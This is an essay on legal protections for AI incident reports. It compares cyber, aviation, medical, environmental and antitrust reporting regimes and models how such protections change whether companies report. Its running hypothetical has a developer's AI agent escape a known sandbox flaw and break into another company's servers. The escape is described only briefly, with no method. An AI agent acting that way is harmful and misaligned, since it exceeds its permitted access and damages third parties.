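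The change also covered fingerprints already in the system, including those of recognised refugees, whose records had until then been blocked. A new regulation, which has applied since June 2026, lowers the minimum age for fingerprinting from 14 to six and adds names and facial images. Purpose limitation could not have prevented any of this, because the legislature that sets a database's purposes can add new ones later. A person who objects must persuade a court that the new law is disproportionate. A later law could also open AI incident reports already on file to new uses, as with American tax returns.

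### Recent changes to the test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and has since made it easier to use data for a new purpose. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 inserted Article 8A into the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), along with a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible. The list includes collecting tax, safeguarding vulnerable people and complying with a legal obligation or a court order, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. The list also includes detecting and prosecuting crime, so a British authority could send Tarn's report to a prosecutor without applying the five factors, provided that the transfer was necessary. Ministers may add to the list by regulation, and Kennedys warns that people may find it hard to foresee how others will use their data.

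In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower change to Article 5(1)(b) as part of a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The change would treat further use for archives, research and statistics as compatible without applying the five factors. It would not affect how enforcement agencies use incident reports.

### Tarn's report, line by line

The GDPR protects people, so an authority has to separate the parts of Tarn's report about people from the parts about the company and its model.

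| In the report | Personal data? | May an authority reuse it for another law? |
|---|---|---|
| The date, the sandbox flaw and what the agent did | No | Yes, as far as the GDPR is concerned |
| The head of security's name and signature | Yes | Only for a compatible purpose or under an authorising law |
| The engineer's emailed warning | Yes, about both the engineer and the head of security | Only for a compatible purpose or under an authorising law |
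| Tarn's failure to fix the flaw for three months | Usually not | Yes, unless it points to a particular employee |

A consumer regulator that wanted to fine Tarn would need only the first and last rows. The AI authority could remove the names and send the rest, and Tarn could not object under the GDPR. Removing the names would help the staff but may not be enough. Tarn has only one head of security, so a report that mentions the job title still identifies the person. The authority would have to remove the title as well, or treat the passage as personal data.

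If a founder had never incorporated, information about the business would also be information about its owner, and purpose limitation could cover the whole report. The same difference in legal form gives an unincorporated founder a privilege against self-incrimination in the United States.

Even the staff have less protection than a use bar would give them. If the AI authority sent the engineer's email to a prosecutor without a legal basis, the engineer could complain to the data-protection regulator and claim compensation for any harm, but the email might stay in the prosecutor's file. The GDPR leaves national law to decide whether a criminal court must exclude evidence that an authority obtained unlawfully, and many European courts weigh the breach against the seriousness of the crime. In *DB v Consob* the CJEU protected a person's refusal to answer, which may not help the head of security,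 who has already written the report.

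## Reporting laws that bar use of the report

Tarn needs a use bar if it wants to protect the company as well as the people named in its report. Congress and the EU have written several, for reports on cyberattacks, aviation, medicine and transport. They differ in what they cover, whom they restrain, which proceedings they apply to, whether investigators may follow up leads from a report, and how a filer loses protection. The most protective American ones mostly cover voluntary reports, whereas AI developers' reports are mandatory.

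### A victim's report of a cyberattack

The main American exception is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their networks. Companies will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

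Section 681e, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, contains the use bar, which has two main parts. The first prohibits federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company, or taking enforcement action against it, using information about the incident "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency". Because of the word "solely", a regulator that learns the same facts from a newspaper or a whistleblower may act on them.

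Under the other part, nobody may obtain the report in discovery, offer it in evidence or otherwise use it in any trial or hearing before a federal or state court or regulator. The same goes for drafts and other documents that the company created for "the sole purpose" of preparing the report. A similar clause in the state AI laws would stop Colby from demanding Tarn's own copy in a lawsuit. The protection does not cover records that the company would have created anyway, so the engineer's email would stay open to discovery. So would an internal review that Tarn wrote partly for its regulator and partly to fix the sandbox.

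A separate clause forbids lawsuits based solely on the act of reporting. Customers can still sue a company for the poor security that let the attacker in.

Congress had in mind companies like Colby, the victim in Tarn's case. If Colby were in a covered sector, it would have to report the break-in, and no regulator could use the report to punish it for weak security. Tarn would get no such protection, because Section 681e lets federal officials use a report to investigate and prosecute "an offense arising out of a cyber incident". The FBI could therefore use Colby's report to pursue Tarn.

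That exception does little harm to a victim, because the offender is usually somebody else. In an AI law, the company that reports is the one whose system broke in. If a legislature copied the exception, investigators could use Tarn's report to build a criminal case against Tarn. The rule on evidence would keep the report out of the trial but not the engineer's email, so Tarn would have roughly the protection that bare use immunity gives a witness.

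CIRCIA is less clear about whether regulators may follow up leads from a report. A regulator that reads about the email and then demands it from Tarn has arguably used the report to regulate, which the Act forbids. The regulator would answer that it got the email from Tarn's files, not "solely" from the report, and that the Act preserves discovery of documents that existed anyway. Congress could have settled this by copying its own clause on hazardous chemical releases, which expressly covers information that officials obtain by exploiting a notice.

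### How a company loses CIRCIA's protection

The Act sets no fine for failing to report. Under section 681d, the head of CISA may ask a company for information if there is reason to believe it has hidden an incident. The company's reply has the same protection as a report. If the company has not replied adequately after 72 hours, the head of CISA may issue a subpoena, and the answers to it are not protected against use by regulators. CISA may pass those answers to the Attorney General or a federal regulator if the facts may justify prosecution or enforcement, and they may use the answers in those proceedings.

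The threat of losing protection against regulators is fairly mild, because a company can stay silent, wait for CISA's letter and keep its protection by answering in time. CISA may hear of an attack from customers or other victims, so waiting carries some risk. An agency that oversees AI developers would often have no such source, so a rule like section 681d would give those developers little reason to come forward first.

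The bar on regulatory use also does not apply to a government body that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Congress presumably thought that a regulator should not lose information because it had given up its own form. A company that files only with CISA under such an arrangement avoids a second report, but the regulator can then use the CISA report.

The choice will come up often. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a government count of at least 45 cyber reporting requirements at 22 federal agencies. CIRCIA excuses a company from filing with CISA if it already sends similar information to another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. The bar on regulatory use does not apply to that other agency, because it did not get the information through CISA. *White House cyber leader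 says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the new rules into existing ones. Companies have asked for this, but each report merged with another agency's form could narrow the protection from regulatory use.

No court has tested any of this, because CISA has not finished the rule that starts the reporting duty. It published a proposal in April 2024, missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, and only federal civilian agencies had to report (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The government has not published the final text, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Last Call for Public Comment on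 DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule will settle who must report and what they must report, but it cannot remove the use bar, which is in the statute.

### The 2015 law and its expiry dates

Companies that voluntarily share cybersecurity information have relied on an older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It covers "cyber threat indicators", technical details such as the address an attack came from or the flaw it exploited. Section 1505 of the U.S. Code forbids lawsuits against a private company for sharing these indicators as the law prescribes. Under the same section, nobody has a duty to share them.

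The 2015 law also bars regulators from using the indicators, but the bar covers only regulation of a company's "lawful activities" or actions it took to comply with mandatory standards. Enforcement usually concerns unlawful activities, so the clause protects a company that monitors its network or shares data but offers much less to one that broke a rule. Congress left out the word "lawful" when it passed CIRCIA seven years later, which makes the newer bar considerably stronger.

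Congress gave the 2015 law an expiry date and has since kept it going with short extensions. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law has lapsed a handful of times in two years, and a House spending bill would extend it only briefly (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

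The law continues to protect information that a company shared before a lapse. A company that finds a threat during a lapse has to decide whether to share it without knowing if Congress will restore the protection. That uncertainty is uncomfortable when sharing is voluntary, and it would be worse for a developer legally required to report within 72 hours.

### Reports that go to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about the near miss.

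The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for the reports to go instead to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Anyone in aviation can file, including pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and controllers. NASA analyses the reports and publishes what it learns.

Section 91.25 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The bar therefore covers leads drawn from a report, which makes it wider than the oil-spill clause that Congress cut back in 1990. However, it restrains only the FAA and does not address private lawsuits.

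Anonymity fills much of that gap. Each form has a strip with the reporter's details, which NASA stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA also deletes anything that could identify the people in the report. A court cannot order NASA to produce a name it no longer has. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a guidance circular, states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

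The protection excludes accidents and crimes. Before removing the names, NASA sends reports of possible crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

The bar on use would be worth little by itself to a pilot who strayed into restricted airspace, because the FAA often has radar data. So the FAA adds a second promise. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

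- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The promise applies even when the FAA has independent evidence, a protection no use bar can offer. It is also the reason to keep the stamped strip.

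An AI version of this programme would have helped Tarn's engineer, who could have reported the sandbox flaw three months before anything happened. It would have done little for Tarn's head of security after the break-in, because entering another company's servers looks like a crime and the agency would have sent the report to prosecutors with the name still on it. Under the NASA programme's circular, people must still file any reports that other rules require, and section 91.25 does not protect those reports.

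### Protecting the airline as well

A similar protection covers airlines' flight data. Under the Flight Operational Quality Assurance programme, an airline collects data from the recorders on routine flights and looks for dangerous patterns, such as steep approaches to a particular airport. The FAA began a trial in 1995. Airlines and pilots' unions supported it, but said they would leave unless the FAA put protection from enforcement into its regulations. In 2000 Congress told the FAA to propose such a rule.

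The FAA first proposed to give up punitive uses of the data but keep the power to use it in "remedial" enforcement. It dropped that distinction in the final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). Under the rule, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule does not mention evidence that the FAA finds by following up the data.

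In return for this protection, the airline must get the FAA's approval for its plan, send the agency combined statistics from many flights, and tell it about each correction. The airline keeps the records of individual flights. The FAA can withdraw approval if the airline does not correct a danger that the data reveal, but the airline then loses protection only for data it collects afterwards. A frontier developer could run a similar programme with its agents' activity logs. Under those terms, Tarn would have risked losing protection for future logs by failing to fix a known flaw, but its old logs would have stayed out of an enforcement case.

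Employees' reports to their own airline go through the Aviation Safety Action Program. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a committee of the FAA, the airline and usually the union reviews each report. If all members agree to accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee. If the committee rejects it, the employee may face enforcement, so employees learn whether they are protected only after admitting what they did.

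Neither programme gives an airline a clear defence against private lawsuits. After a Comair jet took off from the wrong runway in Kentucky in 2006 and 49 people died, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for employees' safety reports. A judge in Florida had recognised a limited privilege in 1997, after an American Airlines crash in Colombia. Neither judge had a statute to apply, and the results depended on how each weighed safety against the families' need for evidence.

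Section 44735 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2012, bars the FAA from releasing this data to the public. In 2024 Congress extended the rule to data from safety management systems, including systems that regulations require, and to other federal agencies that get the data from the FAA. The rule does not stop the FAA from acting on data that a company had to provide.

### Compulsory reports in European aviation

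EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, goes further by protecting compulsory reports as well as voluntary ones. Pilots, engineers, controllers and other staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours of learning of them. Their employers then have 72 hours to tell the national authority.

Article 15 forbids member states, the EU's aviation agency and companies to use this information "in order to attribute blame or liability", or for anything except aviation safety. The article resembles the purpose limitation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation but also covers information about companies and machines.

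Article 16 adds protection for individuals. States must not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. If an authority or employer brings administrative or disciplinary proceedings, it may not use the report against the person who filed it or anyone named in it. The Regulation defines a reporter as an individual, so an airline must rely mainly on Article 15.

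Staff lose the protection if they commit wilful misconduct or show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Tarn's head of security ignored a written warning for three months, and an authority would certainly cite that. Whether it was bad enough to remove the protection would depend on how obvious the danger looked at the time and what else the security team had to fix.

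National criminal law also takes precedence over the ban on starting proceedings. The Regulation only requires aviation authorities and the courts to agree in advance on how to balance justice against the supply of safety information. Pilots in some member states may therefore be much better able to predict what prosecutors will do than pilots in others.

### Hospitals, railways and roads

American hospitals can report medical errors to patient safety organisations, private bodies listed by the federal health department that study the errors. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives these reports unusually broad protection, which covers hospitals as well as doctors. Nobody may subpoena the reports or use them as evidence in civil, criminal, administrative or disciplinary proceedings, in federal or state courts. A judge may allow a report to be disclosed for a criminal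 trial, but only after finding in private that it contains evidence of a crime, is material and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The Act does not protect the patient's medical record or anything the hospital keeps outside its safety-reporting system. It also leaves other reporting duties unchanged, which has caused most of the litigation. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) the Kentucky Supreme Court held that a hospital could not shield an incident report that state regulations required it to create. The health department took a similar view in 2016, as did Florida's Supreme Court in 2017. Hospitals objected that they could not easily tell which of their papers the state required. An incident report like Tarn's, which a statute requires, would not be protected.

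Hospitals must report deaths that a medical device may have caused. Congress barred private parties from using these reports in civil lawsuits unless the filer knew the report was false, but the regulator may use them. The device's manufacturer must also report, and its only protection is a regulation stating that a report is not necessarily an admission of fault.

Since 1910, railways have had to report accidents to the federal government, and nobody may use any part of the report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The government can still fine the railway. This is almost the reverse of the NASA programme, which restricts the regulator but not private claimants.

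Federal bars like these override state courts' ordinary evidence rules. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress may do that. The case concerned surveys of accident sites, which states and counties must conduct to get federal money for improving dangerous roads. Many of them feared that the surveys would help injured drivers sue. In 1987 Congress barred the surveys and their data as evidence in such lawsuits. It later extended the bar to discovery, and in 1995 to data that an agency had merely "collected" for a survey.

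Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a collision at a junction in Washington State in July 1996. Pierce County had asked for federal money to improve the junction and got it three weeks after her death. Guillen asked for the accident records and the county refused. The state's supreme court sided with him, holding that Congress could not keep a state's accident records out of that state's courts.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress did have this power. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Congress could reasonably expect the protection to lead to more diligent surveys and franker discussion, and therefore to safer roads, which Congress may promote under its power over interstate commerce. For the same reason, a federal bar on the use of AI incident reports could probably bind the state court that hears Colby's negligence claim.

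Thomas then read the bar narrowly, because a privilege keeps relevant evidence from a court. It covers information an agency compiles or collects for the federal programme, but not the same information held by an agency that gathered it for another purpose. If a sheriff writes an accident report for police work and sends a copy to the roads department, only the department's copy is protected. Claimants are therefore no worse off than if the federal programme had never existed.

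Under that approach, the law would protect the copy of the engineer's email attached to Tarn's incident report but not the original in Tarn's email system. Colby could get the original in discovery if its lawyers knew to ask for it, and a well-framed request for messages about the sandbox would probably turn it up.

| Report | Filing | Government enforcement | Private damages claims | Evidence found through the report |
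|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents (CIRCIA) | Required, once the rule takes effect | Barred unless the regulator accepts the same report | Barred | Open to prosecutors, unclear for regulators |
| NASA aviation reports | Voluntary | Barred for the FAA | Not covered | Barred for the FAA |
| Airline flight data | Voluntary | Barred for the FAA | Not covered | Not mentioned |
| EU aviation reports | Required and voluntary | Barred, mainly for the benefit of staff | Depends on national law | No proceedings over honest mistakes known only from a report |
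| Patient safety reports | Voluntary | Barred | Barred | Original records stay open |
| Railway accident reports | Required | Allowed | Barred | Open |

### What AI reporting can borrow

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and the ones discussed here, to see what AI could learn from them. They found that reporting systems are rarely designed both to learn from accidents and to hold companies to account, because the two aims usually require opposite designs. Mandatory reports generally go to a regulator that can punish the companies, while bodies without that power tend to run voluntary systems. They suggest that a government with both aims may need two systems.

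CIRCIA is a partial exception, since it makes reports compulsory and sends them to an agency that mainly wants to learn from them. Congress could do that fairly easily because the company reporting a cyberattack is the victim. A frontier developer reporting that its own agent broke into a system is closer to a pilot reporting a mistake, so the European aviation rules are probably the better model. They require the report and protect people who make honest errors, but withdraw that protection from people who knowingly took an obvious risk. An AI version would help Tarn only if it extended the protection in Article 16 to companies.

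Wei and Heim also recommend considering phased reports for severe incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and the results of the investigation later. A legislature could let enforcers use the notice, which contains little that they could not find out for themselves, but bar use of the results. Tarn would then say in its notice on the Wednesday that an agent had escaped and entered Colby's servers, and the engineer's email would first appear in the protected part.

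The NASA programme has worked well enough to draw more than two million reports, of which NASA enters less than a fifth in its database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. But a similar system that NASA runs for rail workers' close calls failed. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Even with the same trusted recipient, a promise not to punish was evidently not enough to bring companies in.

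Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to report voluntarily. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details, harm from their models can occur in any industry, and the unions that help run some aviation schemes hardly exist in AI companies. A voluntary channel would still be useful for near misses, which the state AI laws mostly do not cover. It would work best if employees could use it without their company's permission, as pilots can. Tarn's engineer could then have told someone outside the company about the sandbox flaw before it led to an incident.

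## Whether protection produces more reports

Legislatures protect incident reports because they expect protection to produce more of them. Economists have worked out when that should happen, and research on aviation, pollution and price-fixing provides some evidence of whether it does. Protection clearly brings in more reports of small problems, but there is much less evidence that it persuades companies to reveal their own serious failures.

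### The price of silence

The standard model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If a violator stays silent, the authorities will find out with probability p and impose a sanction s, so the expected sanction is p times s. The violator will report if the total loss from reporting is no greater than that.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the state would trace the break-in at Colby to Tarn without Tarn's report, and that Tarn would then owe $10 million in fines under various laws. If Tarn stays silent, it will pay $2 million on average. It will not report if it must pay the full $10 million, but it will if the state reduces the total for companies that report to slightly less than $2 million.

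This discount does not weaken deterrence, because an incident costs Tarn about $2 million on average whether or not it reports. The state saves the expense of finding the companies that report, and those companies face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. Suppose that fixing the sandbox flaw would have cost $800,000, and that leaving it gave the agent a 50% chance of escaping. Leaving the flaw would then have an expected cost of $1 million, so a company that did the calculation would fix it.

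Private lawsuits change the result. Suppose Colby's negligence claim would cost Tarn $5 million, and Colby also has a 20 per cent chance of identifying Tarn unaided. Silence then has an expected cost of $3 million, which is 20 per cent of the $10 million fine and the $5 million claim combined. If the report is certain to lead Colby to Tarn, reporting costs $7 million with the discounted fine and $5 million if the state waives the fine. The state would have to pay Tarn $2 million for reporting to cost no more than silence.

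A penalty for failing to report encourages reporting less than its size suggests, because a company pays it only if someone discovers the incident. The Illinois maximum of $1 million for a first violation adds only $200,000 to the average cost of not reporting. Even if the state waived its own fine for companies that report, the penalty would have to reach $10 million before Tarn preferred to report. If the state did not reduce that fine at all, the penalty would have to reach $60 million.

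A full use bar has a much larger effect. It covers leads as well as the report itself, and it binds both the state and Colby. They can still win with evidence from an independent source, so reporting leaves Tarn's risk at the same $3 million as before. Silence costs $3.2 million, so the small penalty is now enough to make reporting the less expensive choice.

| Rule | Average cost if Tarn reports | Average cost if Tarn stays silent | Does Tarn report? | Does Tarn fix the flaw beforehand? |
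|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines only, no discount | $10m | $2m | No | Yes |
| Fines only, cut to $2m for companies that report | $2m | $2m | Just | Yes |
| Discounted fine, Colby's lawsuit, $1m penalty for silence | $7m | $3.2m | No | Yes |
| Lawsuit and penalty, with a use bar on the state only | $7m | $3.2m | No | Yes |
| Lawsuit and penalty, with a use bar on the state and Colby | $3m | $3.2m | Yes | Yes |
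| The same bar, if it also halves the chance of proving a case from other evidence | $1.5m | $3.2m | Yes | No |
| Complete immunity from fines and lawsuits | $0 | $3.2m | Yes | No |

The last two rows show when protection weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. Since the North case, prosecutors have known how hard it can be to prove that evidence did not come from a protected statement. If that difficulty halved the state's and Colby's chances of winning, an escape would cost Tarn only $1.5 million. Leaving the flaw alone would then cost $750,000 on average, less than fixing it. Complete immunity removes the legal reason to fix anything. A bar that leaves independent evidence usable is a loss to the public only when the company would have reported anyway.

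The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. The first is that a report would certainly lead Colby to Tarn, which may be too strong because all three state laws exempt reports from public-records requests. Even a small leak would matter, though, because under a bar that binds only the state, reporting pays only if it raises Colby's chance of identifying Tarn from 20 per cent to no more than 24 per cent. The second is the low chance of detection. A government that is good at finding incidents has much less need to protect reports of them. If the chance of detection were 80 per cent, silence would cost Tarn $12.8 million and reporting with no protection would cost $15 million, so a discount of $2.2 million would close the gap.

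Kaplow and Shavell also assume that violators know what they have done, but a company often has to investigate to find out. Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment*, models a company that decides first whether to comply, then whether to pay for an internal audit, and then whether to disclose what the audit finds. She concludes that a lower fine for disclosure cannot by itself raise initial compliance, since it only makes a violation cheaper. It can still help, because companies fix the violations they disclose and inspectors can spend their time on companies that disclose nothing.

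### Danish pilots and controllers

Denmark's aviation authority received fewer safety reports after reporters lost protection. In 1997 the country's freedom-of-information law forced the authority to release the contents of the reports. Operators complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007).

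In 2000 the head of Denmark's air traffic controllers' association described on prime-time television why its members did not report their mistakes. The next year parliament voted unanimously to make reporting compulsory and to fine anyone who failed to report. In return, the authority could not reveal reporters' identities, and nobody could punish them on the basis of their reports, except in cases such as gross negligence or substance abuse (SKYbrary, *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, 2024).

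Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year under the new rules, compared with 15 the year before. People who want to protect reports often cite this increase, but the like-for-like increase was about threefold. According to GAIN Working Group E, an international group of aviation safety specialists, reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than regulations allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned events that controllers had not previously reported, and the new rules covered matters as routine as a radio failure.

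Pilots already had a reporting system, so their figures are a better test. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent. The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007, so the increase lasted.

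Nobody can say how much of this came from protection. Denmark introduced the duty to report, the fine, the confidentiality and the promise not to punish in the same month, which in the model means increasing the penalty for silence while reducing the risk of reporting. The company that runs air traffic control also hired investigators, held briefings for its controllers and told them what it had done with their reports.

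The reports seem to have been useful as well as numerous. For every loss of separation, investigators collected radar and voice recordings and interviewed the controllers, so they would soon have noticed a vague or self-serving account. The reports also showed that aircraft were repeatedly straying onto runways, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign to prevent this. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9 in the following three years.

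The apparent safety gain is uncertain because the figures count reports, not events. The jump in 2003 may mean only that the campaign made pilots more aware of the problem, and a later fall could partly reflect fading interest. A real improvement is plausible, though, because analysts traced most of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. GAIN Working Group E warns against reading a rise in reports as a fall in safety. Similarly, a fall in reports does not necessarily mean that safety has improved.

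The Netherlands had the opposite experience. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam in poor visibility because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers in 2000, and the court found them at fault but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, blamed the prosecution for a 50 per cent fall in incident reporting, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen find more widely that reports rise sharply when a system becomes confidential and fall or stop when court proceedings threaten to expose the people who file them.

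NASA's programme, the best-known model for protected reporting, adds little to this evidence. US government auditors noted in 2004 that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal way to evaluate the programme's effectiveness.

### Companies that report their own pollution

Research on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers a situation closer to that of an AI developer, because the companies report on themselves. In the 1990s some companies found through their own audits that they were breaking pollution rules, told regulators and received large fines. Critics usually cited Colorado's penalty against the brewer Coors. The EPA responded in 1995 with its Audit Policy, which offers lower fines instead of barring the use of companies' reports in enforcement.

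The agency divides a fine into the money the company saved by breaking the rule and an extra amount for the gravity of the offence. It waives the extra amount if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly, corrected it within 60 days and met some other conditions. A company that found the violation some other way gets 75 per cent off the extra amount. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused serious harm.

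By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used the policy, and the EPA called this a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations from the policy's case files for 1994 to 1999 with violations that the EPA had found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the disclosed violations and 17 per cent of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any discount, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation and $17,800 for one in the agency's ordinary administrative cases.

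GTE, a telecommunications company, admitted to 511 violations for not telling the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The EPA waived $2.38 million in penalties and charged GTE the $52,264 it had saved by not complying.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's explanation follows from the model. Because the EPA forgives only the gravity part, a company gains by disclosing only if that part's share of the fine is larger than the chance of escaping detection. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the gravity part would have to exceed 80 per cent of the fine. GTE's share was 98 per cent, since paperwork costs little to do properly. The share would be far smaller for a factory that had saved millions by not installing filters. Pfaff and Sanchirico also suggest a second explanation, which matters more for Tarn. A company that discloses an illegal discharge may give evidence to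 private claimants, whereas a late form that the company has since corrected rarely supports a lawsuit. Their data could not show which explanation was right.

Disclosure did have some good effects. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) matched 688 plants that had disclosed Clean Air Act violations with others in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement over the previous two years, for a sample of 19,986. After disclosing, plants received about 20 per cent fewer inspections than their matches, and their inspections in the next five years were more than twice as likely to find no violations.

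Toffel and Short acknowledge that inspectors may have been more lenient with plants they regarded as cooperative. A later version of their paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also looked at pollution and found fewer abnormal toxic releases after disclosure, but only at plants with clean past records. A well-run company may both disclose more and pollute less, so disclosure may have identified the good companies without changing them.

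The threat of discovery seems to matter alongside the discount. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) found that plants were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them, taken enforcement action against them or singled them out for attention. Studies on this point don't all agree, but the result matches what the model predicts when p rises.

An agency that receives many minor disclosures also has to review them. In 2022 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency's screening of electronic disclosures lacked adequate controls for spotting criminal conduct and possible imminent hazards (Kirkland, in *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*).

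### Privilege against immunity

American states went further than the EPA and chose different protections, so researchers could compare them. By 2001, half had some policy on environmental audits. Some made audit documents privileged, which kept them out of discovery and evidence. Some gave immunity from penalties for violations that a company disclosed, and most of these states also had privilege.

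Guerrero and Innes (2013), in *Self-Policing Statutes*, followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. Privilege tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government enforcement, which they attribute to companies auditing themselves more. Sweeping immunity raised toxic pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent it, and governments had to inspect more. Stafford similarly found that, among about 9,500 hazardous-waste facilities between 1992 and 2001, inspections were less likely in states with privilege alone and more likely in states that added immunity.

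This is the best evidence available on the design of a use bar, and it agrees with the bottom rows of the table. Its weakness is that states chose their own laws, and a state that grants immunity to polluters may differ from its neighbours in other ways that affect pollution. Privilege encouraged companies to look for problems and fix them, but did not require them to tell the government anything. That may be more useful than a report, but it does not show that a bar on using compulsory reports would make those reports more candid.

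### Why cartel members confess

Complete immunity works against cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins. In 2009 the economist Nathan Miller compared two decades of cartel prosecutions with a model of how cartels form and collapse. He estimated that the new policy cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59 per cent and raised the rate at which the authorities detected them by 62 per cent. Both figures depend on the model because nobody can count undiscovered cartels. But discoveries rose just after the change and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if there were fewer cartels to find.

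Immunity did not encourage price-fixing, because only one company in a cartel could get it. That company's confession convicted the others, so each member had to worry that another would confess first. Tarn has no accomplices, so giving it immunity would not punish or frighten anyone else. The nearest equivalent to a rival's confession is a report from an employee, such as the engineer, who might go to the authorities before Tarn does.

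Private lawsuits also threatened this policy. Customers of a cartel can normally claim three times their losses, which discouraged companies from confessing. In 2004 Congress changed the law so that a confessing company that helps the claimants owes only for its own share of the harm, without the tripling. Victims still receive compensation, and they gain the confessing company as a witness.

### What investigators leave out

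A protection can also make reports worse. When hackers break into an American company, its lawyers usually hire the security firm that investigates, so they can argue that attorney-client privilege or a related rule keeps the findings out of court. The argument sometimes fails, as it did in 2020, when a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report on its data breach.

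Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on cybersecurity incidents, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators, for a 2023 article. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations for improving security, or to write no report at all. Lawyers also limited which of the company's staff could see the findings. As a result, the people who had to repair the system might never read what had gone wrong.

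Interviews can't show how common these practices are, but the incentive is clear. Lawyers were trying to meet the conditions of an uncertain privilege, which meant running the investigation to serve a future court case. An AI law that protected only documents prepared solely for the regulator, as the federal cyber law does, would encourage the same behaviour. Tarn's lawyers would want one protected report with little detail and as few other records as possible. Counting reports would not reveal this, because Tarn would still have filed on time.

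### A few large developers

The finding that exposure reduces reporting transfers most easily to AI. Danish operators objected within months when the public could read their reports, and frontier developers have far more lawyers to raise such objections. The EPA's experience also suggests that an AI agency offering a modest discount on fines would receive reports of missed deadlines and incomplete frameworks, but seldom of escaped agents whose victims could sue.

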